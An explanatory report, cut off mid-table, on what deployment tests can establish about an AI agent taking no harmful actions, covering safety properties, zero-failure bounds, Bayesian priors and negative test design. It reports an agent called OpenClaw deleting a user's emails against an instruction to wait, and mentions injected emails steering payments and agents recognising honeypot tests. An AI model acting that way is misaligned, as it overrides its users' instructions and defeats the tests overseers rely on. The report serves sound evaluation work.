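# What deployment testing can establish about an AI agent's absence of harmful actions

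## What it means to claim that an agent takes no harmful actions

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, connected to tools that let it send messages, move money, edit files and run code. It often takes many steps in a row with little human input. A chatbot can draft an email but leaves the rest to its user. By contrast, *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (Bhatia, 2026) describes an agent that finds the relevant information, writes the email and sends it.

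People who build or run agents want to say that their agents take no harmful actions. Their evidence is mostly tests in which nobody saw any. How well those tests support the claim depends on what people mean by "no harmful actions", because the phrase covers claims of very different strength.

### Agents, episodes and test settings

Definitions of an agent vary, but most list similar parts. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital media regulator, includes a model, its instructions, a memory and tools. The framework also distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what it has permission to do, from its autonomy, which is how far it chooses its own steps. An agent that can only read a bank statement has a small action-space, even if it plans freely.

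These parts, together with the agent's permissions and surroundings, make up its configuration. Lonkar (2026) points out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that a new line in an agent's memory or a new tool is enough to change its behaviour, even if the model stays the same. A test result therefore applies to a configuration, not to a model. An episode is one complete run of a configuration on one task, and testers inspect its log.

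A deployment test is a test in the live system or in conditions built to match it. The most protected setting is a copy of the live system, such as a mailbox full of invented messages or a bank that moves no money. Shadow mode is the next most protected: the agent receives real inputs, but nobody carries out the actions it proposes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this arrangement for control software, where the new system logs what it would have done while the old one keeps acting. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends it for high-risk uses such as clinical software, so that reviewers can judge the outputs before they can affect a patient. Shadow mode is weaker for testing agents because it doesn't show how they would respond to the results of their actions. If an agent proposes an email to a supplier and nobody sends it, no reply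 comes back, so the log can't show what the agent would have done with the reply.

In a limited release, which engineers call a canary, the agent acts for real on a small share of users or tasks. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, pairs this stage with automatic triggers that restore the old version when, for example, a leak alert fires or the pattern of tool calls looks abnormal. This rollback restores the configuration, as Lonkar notes, but cannot reverse what the agent has already done outside the system, such as sending an email. The last stage is full use with monitoring, when each working day adds episodes to the record.

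### An assistant with three rules

One example will serve throughout. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, follows an assistant that acts for a user through two tools, one that sends an email to an address and one that transfers an amount to a recipient. Three rules bind it:

- The personal-data rule: it never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- The cap rule: its transfers to any one recipient never add up to more than a fixed cap in one day. Let the cap be $1,000.
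- The revocation rule: once the user revokes its access, it sends nothing further, neither email nor money.

In this report, a harmful action is an action or sequence of actions that breaks a stated rule of the deployment. The definition includes sequences because transfers that are each unremarkable can together break the cap rule. For example, if the assistant sends the same plumber $400 three times in one day, the third transfer breaks the rule. A program can check the cap and revocation rules exactly if it has a reliable record of payments and a clock the assistant cannot alter. The personal-data rule is harder to check because a person or program has to judge whether a text contains personal data, and will sometimes be wrong.

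Whether an action is harmful depends on its context. Suppose the assistant pays a landlord $2,400 in rent. If it works for a household that has capped payments at $1,000, this is a violation. If it works for a letting agency that has set the cap at $10,000 and pays that landlord every month, the same payment is correct, and refusing to make it would be a failure.

Authorisation matters as much as the amount. IMDA lists "unauthorised actions" as a separate risk, with the example of an agent that skips an approval required by company policy. Ray tested whether language models could judge authorisation, using task plans from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle untrusted text. The two members of each of 123 pairs had byte-identical actions and instructions, and differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from text that a tool had fetched. Language models then scored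 each member for risk. Without information about the source, a judge could do no better than chance (50 percent). With it, a model with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised member as riskier in about 97 percent of pairs, one with 3 billion did so in 56 percent, and the smallest stayed at chance. So a record of actions that omits who asked for them is not enough to judge whether they were authorised, and even a complete record needs a judge able to use it.

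The three rules also omit some actions that most people would call harmful. For example, the assistant breaks none of them if a stranger persuades it by email to pay a fraudster $900. A report of "no harmful actions" under these rules would still be accurate, so whoever makes the claim has to publish the rules with it.

### Four claims

With the rules fixed, "the assistant does not break the cap" can still mean four things.

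| Claim | Wording for the assistant | What would prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| About the record | In these 400 test episodes, nobody observed a breach of the cap. | A breach that a checker did observe in one of the 400 and the report left out |
| About the rate | On ordinary requests from this household, fewer than 1 episode in 1,000 breaks the cap. | Enough further episodes of the same kind, with breaches clearly more frequent than that |
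| About attackers | Nobody whose only access is to send email to the inbox can make the assistant break the cap. | One such email that works |
| Of impossibility | The assistant cannot break the cap. | One possible course of events that ends above the cap, whether or not it has ever happened |

The claim about the record concerns only the past, and it would be literally true even if a breach occurred that every checker missed. It can also be unclear what was counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) includes an audit of zero and near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI's results covered repeated runs of a single task, Anthropic's counted tasks with thirty attempts at each, and the Gemini report allowed five to thirty attempts depending on the challenge. A "0%" given without counts is even less clear, because two breaches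 in 500 episodes also round to 0%.

A run can also be free of harmful actions because the agent never reached the step where it could have done harm. For example, an assistant that crashes before it opens the payment tool never breaks the cap rule. When the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested agents for data leaks in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), they separately reported the share of safety criteria that did not apply, so that an agent that never reached the risky step would not be mistaken for a safe one.

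A claim about the rate of harmful actions also covers untested episodes of the same kind as those tested. One breach does not refute it. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, about five breaches should be expected in 10,000 episodes, and "fewer than 1 in 1,000" is still true. The claim should define what counts as the same kind of episode. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because it also depends on how testers tried to elicit harm, how they scored it, which threats they considered and how they drew their sample. Changing any of these changes the rate even when the model stays the same. The claim should also state whether its unit is a single attempt or a series of attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which deals with dangerous tasks of many steps, a clean record covers single attempts from prepared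 starting points, whereas the risk in deployment comes from a campaign of many attempts, in which an agent may keep its progress and lose only the failed try.

A claim about attackers means that nobody in a stated class can make the agent take a harmful action, however hard they try. It includes no frequencies, so a single success from within the class refutes it. If the class is people who can only send email, a thief who steals the user's password and rewrites the assistant's instructions is outside it, and the thief's success does not refute the claim. The strength of the claim therefore depends largely on how the class is described. Ray's formal version allows an attacker to alter the text that a safety judge reads by at most a fixed amount, such as a set number of inserted words, while the action itself stays the same. A claim of this type is stronger than a claim about the rate only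 if the class also includes harmless senders, because an assistant could resist every hostile email and still add up a day's payments wrongly.

A claim that harmful actions are impossible covers both accidents and attacks. If the rule is a cap on an assistant's daily payments, a critic can refute the claim without producing a breach, by showing that the assistant has a second payment tool whose transfers nobody adds to the daily total. People who make such a claim should also state its assumptions, which here are that the clock is right and the payment record is complete. They usually rely on a gate, a program outside the model that blocks forbidden actions before they take effect.

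### Why one run can refute and no number can prove

All three of the assistant's rules belong to a class that computer scientists call safety properties. The term is narrower than everyday "safety". Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat one execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences, namely those that have the property. Write σ for a sequence, σᵢ for its first i states, and P for the property. P is a safety property if the following holds for every σ:

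if σ is not in P, then there is some i such that σᵢ followed by β is not in P, for every continuation β.

Every violation is visible within a finite stretch of behaviour, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. Ray calls such a stretch a bad prefix. For the cap rule, the bad prefix ends with the transfer that takes the day's total above $1,000, and the rule is still broken if the money is refunded the next morning. For the revocation rule, the bad prefix ends with the first message or payment after the user withdrew access.

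Some reasonable demands on an assistant are what Alpern and Schneider call liveness properties, which can still be met whatever has happened so far. Ray's example is that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. No finite log can refute this, because the confirmation might still arrive. Adding a deadline turns the demand into a safety property, since a log that shows an hour without a confirmation refutes "a confirmation follows within an hour". Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property, so a mixed instruction such as "pay every approved invoice in the end, and never an unapproved one" can always be separated into the two. An assistant that does nothing satisfies all three rules of the example, so a claim of no harmful actions needs to be accompanied by some evidence that the agent does its job.

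By this definition, one episode can permanently refute a safety property, because its log contains the bad prefix and no later good behaviour can undo that. Logs of clean episodes cannot by themselves prove that the property holds, however many there are. Suppose one assistant always respects the cap, and a second behaves identically in every tested episode but pays out $5,000 when an invoice carries a particular number that never came up. Their test logs are the same, so testers who know nothing else about the system cannot tell which assistant they have.

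Software engineers know this argument from Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". The line closes his discussion of a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Anyone who treats the circuit as a black box can therefore test only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that one has to reason from the circuit's structure instead.

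The remark is too strong if taken literally. Hillel Wayne notes in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* that testing every input does prove correctness when the set of inputs is finite and small enough. This is why the argument above concerns an unrestricted system.

The exception is little help with agents, because the assistant's inputs are all the emails anyone might write, in any order, combined with whatever its memory holds. One clean run doesn't even show that the tested input is safe, because a language model's output is usually partly random. Kaur cites a disclosure from Anthropic about its model Claude 2, in which testers drew five responses to each prompt. For one prompt, the attack succeeded in about half of the responses, so a tester who drew only one might well have recorded a pass.

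Clean runs can still be evidence that an agent is safe, even though they don't prove it. They count as evidence when a dangerous agent would have been unlikely to produce them. Kaur calculates this likelihood for a test of 520 independent prompts. If the true harm rate were 1 in 100, a clean result would occur about 0.5 percent of the time, so getting one is good reason to reject that rate. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, a clean result would occur about 95 percent of the time, so getting one is almost no evidence against that rate. Testers can calculate in advance how rare harm would have to be before a clean result stops being strong evidence against it.

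### Unable or disinclined

An agent may take no harmful actions in a test because it cannot do the harm or because it does not tend to under the test conditions. The logs look the same in both cases, but researchers distinguish the first as a lack of capability and the second as a lack of propensity.

An agent can be unable to cause a harm because it lacks the tool or because its model lacks the skill, and the second kind of inability may not last. An assistant without a payment tool cannot pay anybody, but one that has the tool and lacks the skill for an elaborate fraud may become able to commit it once someone sets it up better. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, report that GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a class of software flaws in one benchmark. When another team gave the same model different supporting software,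 it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt, and all of them when it had several. *Limitations*, a textbook section from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), concludes that a negative result may reflect either a real limit of the model or the evaluators' failure to bring the ability out. One reproduced success is enough to show that an agent is capable, but on Kaur's analysis a clean record provides almost no evidence either way when the harm is rare, because a capable agent would produce nearly the same record as an incapable one.

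Inclination is harder to establish. Barnett and Thiergart discuss honeypots, tests that give a system an opportunity to do harm apparently unobserved. Bad behaviour in a honeypot demonstrates a bad inclination, but a system that behaves well has not been shown to have a good one, since it may have recognised the test or may act differently in a situation nobody tried. That seems right as a point about proof, but good behaviour could still support the weaker conclusion that the system does not often choose to do harm in conditions like those of the test.

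An agent's inclinations can also depend on a single line of text. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to take no action until told. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the routine had worked for weeks on what Yue called a "toy inbox". On the real inbox, the agent began deleting messages. Fortune (2026) quotes Yue comparing its pace to a speedrun. Yue's explanation, reported in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, was that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, a step in which the software condenses earlier text to make room, and that the instruction to wait was lost. This is a user's diagnosis, not the result of an investigation, and Yue admitted that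 part of the episode remained unexplained. If it is correct, the agent's good behavior during the earlier weeks depended on that one instruction. Read-only access to the mailbox would have prevented the deletions even if the instruction had been lost.

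## What a record without failures shows about the harm rate

Testers can use a record without failures to calculate an upper bound on the harm rate, which is the highest rate that the record does not rule out at a chosen level of confidence. The basic calculation assumes that the harm rate is the same in every trial, that the outcomes of the trials are independent, and that testers notice every harm that occurs.

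### The zero-failure bound

If p is the probability that one trial contains a harmful action, the probability that n trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This shrinks as p grows. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which it has shrunk to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

AdvBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If an agent handles all 520 without causing harm, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. An agent with a higher rate would have produced a record without failures less than 5 percent of the time.

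When p is small, the bound can be estimated mentally as 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, which makes np nearly −ln 0.05, or 2.996. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever a report lists no complications. They give the rule for samples above 30. At exactly 30, it gives 10 percent and the exact formula gives 9.5 percent.

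The same equation gives the number of clean trials needed to exclude a given rate, n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Excluding a rate of 1 percent takes 299 clean trials, and excluding 0.1 percent takes 2,995. For the household assistant, 400 clean episodes give a bound of 0.75 percent. This supports the claim that the assistant breaks the cap in fewer than 1 in 100 episodes, but not in fewer than 1 in 1,000, because an assistant that breaks it once in 1,000 episodes would have a 67 percent chance of completing 400 clean episodes.

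A test that allows no harmful actions will also fail some good agents. An agent with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has only a 74 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a harmful action. Testers can allow one harmful action instead, but they then need 473 trials to exclude a rate of 1 percent. The same agent would pass this longer test 92 percent of the time.

Testers have to choose the plan before they see the results. An agent with a harm rate of 1 percent has a 5 percent chance of passing the 299-trial test once, but a 14 percent chance of passing at least one of three fresh attempts. Anyone who reruns the test until the agent passes, and reports only the last run, greatly overstates the evidence.

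Showing that a new version is safer than an old one takes far more trials than bounding one version's harm rate. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts for each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. A benchmark of 520 prompts can therefore support the claim that one agent's rate is below 1 percent but be too small to show that the agent has improved.

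### What 95 percent confidence means

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain what confidence means in classical statistics. Being 95 percent confident that a failure rate is below some limit means that, if the rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5 percent. It doesn't mean the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below the limit.

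The share of harmful configurations among those that pass a test depends on how many were harmful to begin with, as well as on how strict the test is. Suppose a company tests 1,000 configurations, of which 990 do harm in 1 percent of trials and 10 never do. Each goes through 299 trials, enough to exclude a 1 percent harm rate with 95 percent confidence if no harm occurs. About 49 of the 990 pass by luck, as do all 10 harmless ones, so 83 percent of the configurations that pass have the harm rate the test was supposed to exclude. If half of the 1,000 had been harmless, the figure would be about 5 percent with the same test.

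Kalra and Paddock make a related point in a footnote to *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars. Once the bound has been calculated from the data, the true rate is either below it or not. The 95 percent confidence level describes how often the method gives a correct bound over many uses.

The upper bound is also not an estimate of the harm rate. Suppose a household's old assistant is known to exceed the cap in 0.5 percent of episodes, and a new one has completed 520 episodes without exceeding it. If the household treats the new assistant's upper bound of 0.57 percent as its rate, it will keep the old one, even though we would expect the old one to exceed the cap two or three times in the same test.

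### A clean record as evidence between two rates

A bound leaves open how far the record should change anyone's mind. Kaur answers this by comparing two hypotheses: that the harm rate is an unacceptable u, or that it is an acceptable s. The weight of a clean record is the ratio of its probabilities under the two:

Λ = ((1 − u)/(1 − s))ⁿ

People update their opinion by using Λ to multiply their odds that the agent is unacceptable. A value of 1 means the record is no evidence, and smaller values favour the acceptable rate.

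Kaur usually sets s at half of u because halving harm is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. With u at 1 percent and 520 clean trials, Λ is 0.073. Someone who began with even odds would put the probability of the unacceptable rate at about 7 percent. With u at 0.1 percent, the same 520 trials give a Λ of 0.77, and that probability would be about 44 percent.

For small rates, Λ is roughly e^(−n(u − s)), so reducing it to a chosen threshold τ takes about −ln τ / (u − s) clean trials. The table gives exact values, with s set to half of u in every row except the first, which needs no second hypothesis.

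| What the clean record should achieve | u = 1% | u = 0.1% | u = 0.01% | u = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude u at 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Halve the odds of u | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight public benchmarks Kaur examined had 2,100 items. That is more than enough for the first column, but only enough to halve the odds in the second.

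If testing is limited to N trials, there is a harm rate below which no clean record can meet the chosen threshold. Kaur sets the limit at 100,000 trials and requires only that a clean record halve the odds. The boundary is then ln 2 / (100,000 × 0.5), or about 1 in 72,000. If the unacceptable rate is lower than that, a larger choice of prompts doesn't help, because even 100,000 trials would be too likely to produce a clean record.

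That boundary depends on how much the record must lower the odds and which rate u is compared with. Requiring a hundredfold cut in the odds moves it to about 1 in 11,000. Comparing u with a rate of zero, instead of half of u, moves it only to about 1 in 144,000. The boundary is probably at a higher rate for agents than for chatbots, since a many-step episode costs more to run and check than one prompt. For a developer who can afford 10,000 episodes, it is about 1 in 7,200.

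Kaur's result applies to one rate under one scoring rule. If testers also count near misses, such as an attempted payment that would have broken the cap, the rate of counted events rises and may cross the boundary. Attack campaigns can also yield more evidence per trial if they succeed much more often against unsafe agents than safe ones.

### When one harm outweighs a clean record

Kaur also compares a clean record with a record that contains one harm. The likelihood ratio for one harm in n trials is

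(u/s) × ((1 − u)/(1 − s))^(n − 1)

The first factor is 2 when s is half of u, which counts against the agent. The second factor comes from the trials without harm and counts in the agent's favour. With 520 trials and u at 0.1 percent, their product is 1.54, so one harm raises the odds that the agent has the unacceptable rate by about half. If none of the 520 trials had caused harm, those odds would have fallen by less than a quarter.

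A clean record and a single observed harm are equally strong evidence when u is about ln 2 / n, which is 1 in 750 for 520 trials and 1 in 144,000 for 100,000 trials. The observed harm is stronger evidence than the clean record for harms rarer than this, and weaker for more common ones.

Kaur's example of the second case is a rate of 1 percent, where a clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harm, measured on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, both results are evidence in the agent's favor. An agent with a 1 percent rate should do harm about five times in 520 trials, so even a record with one harm fits the lower rate better. In a test of this size, a single harm no longer counts against the agent once u is above about 1 in 375, though it still refutes any claim that the agent never does harm.

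### How much evidence a release needs

The threshold τ can come from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unacceptable agent divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing is the better choice if the odds that the agent is unacceptable, after the test, are no higher than 1/L. Those odds are the prior odds O multiplied by Λ. The clean record therefore has to satisfy

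Λ ≤ 1/(L × O)

Kaur's example is a regulator who considers a wrong release 100 times as bad as a delay and begins with even odds. The threshold is then 0.01, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table. The regulator would need 915 clean trials if the unacceptable rate is 1 percent, and 92,097 if it is 0.01 percent.

The prior odds affect the answer as much as the costs do. If the regulator began with odds of 1 to 10 that the agent is unacceptable, the threshold would be 0.1 and the required trials would fall by half. With odds of 1 to 100, the threshold would be 1, and the rule would permit release without a test. The formula is useful because people must state these numbers to use it, but it doesn't show whether their prior odds are reasonable.

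### Trials that resemble one another

So far, every trial has counted as a fresh piece of evidence. Test authors often write a few dozen templates and vary the wording, so an agent that handles one version of a fake invoice will probably handle the next nine as well. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of trials in a family, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within it, from 0 for independent trials to 1 for trials that always turn out alike. The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 trials count as about 274. With families of 25 at the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4, so the 520 trials count as about 153.

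Using 274 instead of 520 in the zero-failure formula raises the upper bound from 0.57 to about 1.09 percent. Kaur warns that this result is only a rough guide, because the design effect corrects variances, and recommends modelling the dependence directly. One such model, the beta-binomial, lets the harm rate vary between families and gives a bound of about 0.82 percent for 52 families of ten with the same correlation. The shortcut's bound is therefore too high in this case, but ignoring the families makes the bound too low. If every member of a family always behaved alike, the 520 trials would count as only 52 independent trials, and the bound would be 5.6 percent.

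The correction is possible only if testers publish what they counted. In its Claude 2 disclosure, Anthropic reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But each prompt had five responses, 1,640 in all, and Anthropic didn't report how many of those were harmful. The disclosure therefore lacks the harm rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users. In nine disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harms and trials, and none that described how the trials depended on each other.

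### Stopping early and testing several rules

Testers can run fewer trials by checking the evidence as it comes in. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (2026), do this with the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. They report that when the capability is absent, this test needs up to 40 percent fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantees.

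The test updates a likelihood ratio after each trial and stops when the ratio reaches one of two limits. Suppose testers want to distinguish a harm rate of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent, and accept a 5 percent chance of passing the worse agent and a 10 percent chance of failing the better one. Each clean trial multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each harm multiplies it by 10. The agent passes if the ratio falls to 0.05/0.9 and fails if it rises to 0.95/0.1. An agent that does no harm passes after 320 trials, whereas the fixed plan with one permitted harm requires 473. It takes about 254 clean trials to offset one harm, and an agent that does harm in any of the first six trials fails immediately.

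No stopping rule can pass an agent after fewer than 299 harm-free trials and keep the 5 percent limit on false passes, because an agent with a 1 percent harm rate completes 298 trials without harm more than 5 percent of the time. A sequential test therefore saves trials compared with a plan that allows for some harms, but not compared with the simple zero-failure test.

Testing for several kinds of harm raises the chance that at least one clean result is luck. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adjust for this with standard corrections. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides the permitted chance of error by the number of claims. If testers make a separate claim about each of the assistant's three rules, each claim is allowed a 1.67 percent chance of error, and ruling out a harm rate of 1 percent takes 408 clean episodes instead of 299. They can avoid the correction by making one claim about the rate at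 which the assistant breaks any of the three rules. When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations, several widely cited negative findings had too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

### Rates too low to test

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed, in aircraft and other systems where a software failure can kill. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a limit of one failure per billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once every 10 billion hours. Observing one failure would take on average about 1.14 million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

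The requirement is more reasonable than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a similar one of fewer than one critical failure in a billion hours. At that rate, the probability of at least one such failure across 1,000 aircraft over 30 years is still about 0.1, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli used data on six programs to examine whether testers could find faults, fix them and extrapolate from the improving trend. For one program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and fixing them improves reliability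 less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which testing can rule out only with another long run without failures.

Littlewood and Strigini also derived a rule of thumb for someone with no prior knowledge. After a period without failure, the system has a 50:50 chance of running for another period of the same length without one. Someone would therefore have to observe a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds of another billion. For an agent, 520 clean episodes would justify even odds that the next 520 will also be clean.

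Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs infrequently. The number of inputs matters, not the hours of operation, so a system that receives one input a day could be tested in little over a year if each test took a tenth of a second. Developers can likewise run many copies of an agent side by side, faster than a household would use one. But Butler and Finelli doubted that such systems could be tested this quickly, because they tend to do more work on each input and somebody must also decide whether each answer was right. Both objections apply to agents with long episodes.

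Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers in the United States, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The zero-failure formula gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would take the same fleet about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a similar test for injuries would take about 4 million miles.

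Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove low death rates by test driving before release. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, reported in 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million fully autonomous miles by the end of June, with 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers. But the cars drove those miles in passenger service, not in a test completed beforehand, and the 95 percent figure is a comparison of crash rates, not a record without failures. Kalra and Paddock's argument about what a company can show before release still stands.

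The requirement is less extreme for many agents. A household that accepts a rate below one breach in 1,000 episodes needs 2,995 episodes without a breach, which a developer could run. A payment company that wants a rate below one in 100 million would need about 300 million, so it would need some other kind of evidence.

### What prior knowledge can add

The zero-failure bound ignores everything known about a system before the test. Bayesian statisticians object to this, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that prior information is especially valuable when nobody has yet seen the event. A Bayesian starts with a probability distribution over possible harm rates, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. The result is a direct statement about the rate, such as "there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 0.1 percent", which classical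 confidence doesn't give.

When the data contain no harms, the estimated harm rate depends directly on the choice of prior, even among priors meant to express ignorance. After 520 trials without harm, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives a 95 percent upper bound of 0.57 percent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives a bound of 0.37 percent and an expected rate half as high as the first prior's.

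Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for using prior knowledge without inventing the parts one doesn't have. Zhao and colleagues apply it to self-driving cars. For a clean record it works as follows:

1. The assessor states one belief that the evidence supports: with probability θ, the harm rate is no higher than a very low target ε.
2. The assessor names the bound p to be shown, which is higher than ε. Many priors are consistent with the stated belief, and the method looks for the one that gives the least confidence in p after a clean test.
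3. That worst prior has only two points. It puts the probability θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the target. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where the agent misses the bound but has the best chance of passing the test anyway.
4. Updating this prior with n clean trials gives the lowest confidence consistent with the stated belief:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

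This is the same arithmetic as Kaur's, with p as the unacceptable rate and ε as the acceptable one. Kaur chooses the two rates for comparison, while Zhao and colleagues prove that no other prior consistent with the belief gives a worse answer.

In their main example, the target is one hundredth of human drivers' death rate. If the assessor is 90 percent confident beforehand that the car meets this target, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95 percent confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is only 10 percent confident beforehand, the car needs 476 million miles without a death, well above RAND's 275 million.

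For an agent, take a bound of 1 in 1,000 and a target of 1 in 10,000. The formula then gives these numbers of clean episodes for 95 percent confidence:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

The classical test needs 2,995 clean episodes, so strong prior confidence reduces the number required by almost three quarters, though 95 percent means something different in each method. No number of clean episodes can support a bound below the target, because the assessor has expressed no belief about rates that low and the worst prior therefore gives them no probability.

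The 90 percent is therefore the most important number in the argument, and it needs evidence to support it. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be that good after long use. Failure-free simulation can raise it further. They are more hopeful about justifying a high figure for a simple safety component, such as one that stops a car, than for the learned software that drives it. The assistant's equivalent of that safety component is a gate that enforces the cap.

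Even a perfect track record supports only limited confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 percent takes eight successes and no failures. They add that software engineers have no agreed way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, so the earlier successes may not count at all. That doubt seems especially serious for an agent whose developer has just replaced its model.

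The method can also make an assessor too optimistic if the prior was chosen for a different claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only in relation to a particular claim. The worst prior for "the rate is below 1 in 1,000" is not necessarily the worst one for "the next 1,000 episodes will be clean".

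Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that a growing clean record first raises confidence in a bound on the failure rate and then lowers it if the assessor suspects that the trials tend to turn out alike, perhaps because the test cases are too easy or the checker misses failures. In their example, an assessor is 75 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. If the assessor also has a 1 percent suspicion that every trial would turn out the same way, the worst-case confidence in the bound is about 98 percent after 50,000 clean trials but only about 34 percent after 500,000. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would be expected to fail about five times in 500,000 trials, so a flaw in the test has become the likelier explanation for the clean record.

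Salako and Zhao find one exception for software simple enough that it may have no faults. Perfect software would also produce an endless clean record, so further clean trials no longer count against the software. If the assessor is 70 percent confident that the software is perfect and has the same 1 percent suspicion that the test never fails anything, the worst-case confidence rises towards 98.6 percent and levels off, because further clean trials cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

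## Negative tests and whether a harmful action would be noticed

The upper bounds calculated so far assume that every trial gave the agent a chance to do harm and that the testers would have noticed any harm it did. The first assumption depends on how testers design each case. The second depends on their detector, the program, model or person that marks an episode as harmful or clean.

### Building a negative test

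In conventional software engineering, a negative test feeds a program invalid input, such as the date 31 February, and checks that the program rejects it without crashing. A negative test for an agent gives the agent the chance to do something forbidden and checks that it does not. The input in these tests is usually valid, such as an ordinary email or invoice.

A test can reveal little because of the inputs chosen for it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from fuzz testing, in which engineers generate a program's inputs automatically. If a function turns every negative number into zero, testing it with only negative numbers shows almost nothing about the function. A negative test of an agent is just as uninformative if nothing in the test case could have led the agent to take the action it should avoid.

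To avoid this, the tester states the forbidden action precisely, makes it possible, and gives the agent a reason to take it. A payment tool that rejects large transfers would produce a pass whatever the agent tried, so the test account needs money in it and a tool that will move it. The tester also writes a twin of the case in which the same action is right, and records what happened to the system as well as what the agent said. For the household assistant, the three rules could become these cases:

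| Rule | Forbidden action, with a reason to take it | Twin in which the action is right | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | An electrician who is not on the approved list asks for the babysitter's phone number, to arrange a visit the user wants. | The same request from an electrician on the list | Every outgoing email in full, with attachments and hidden recipients |
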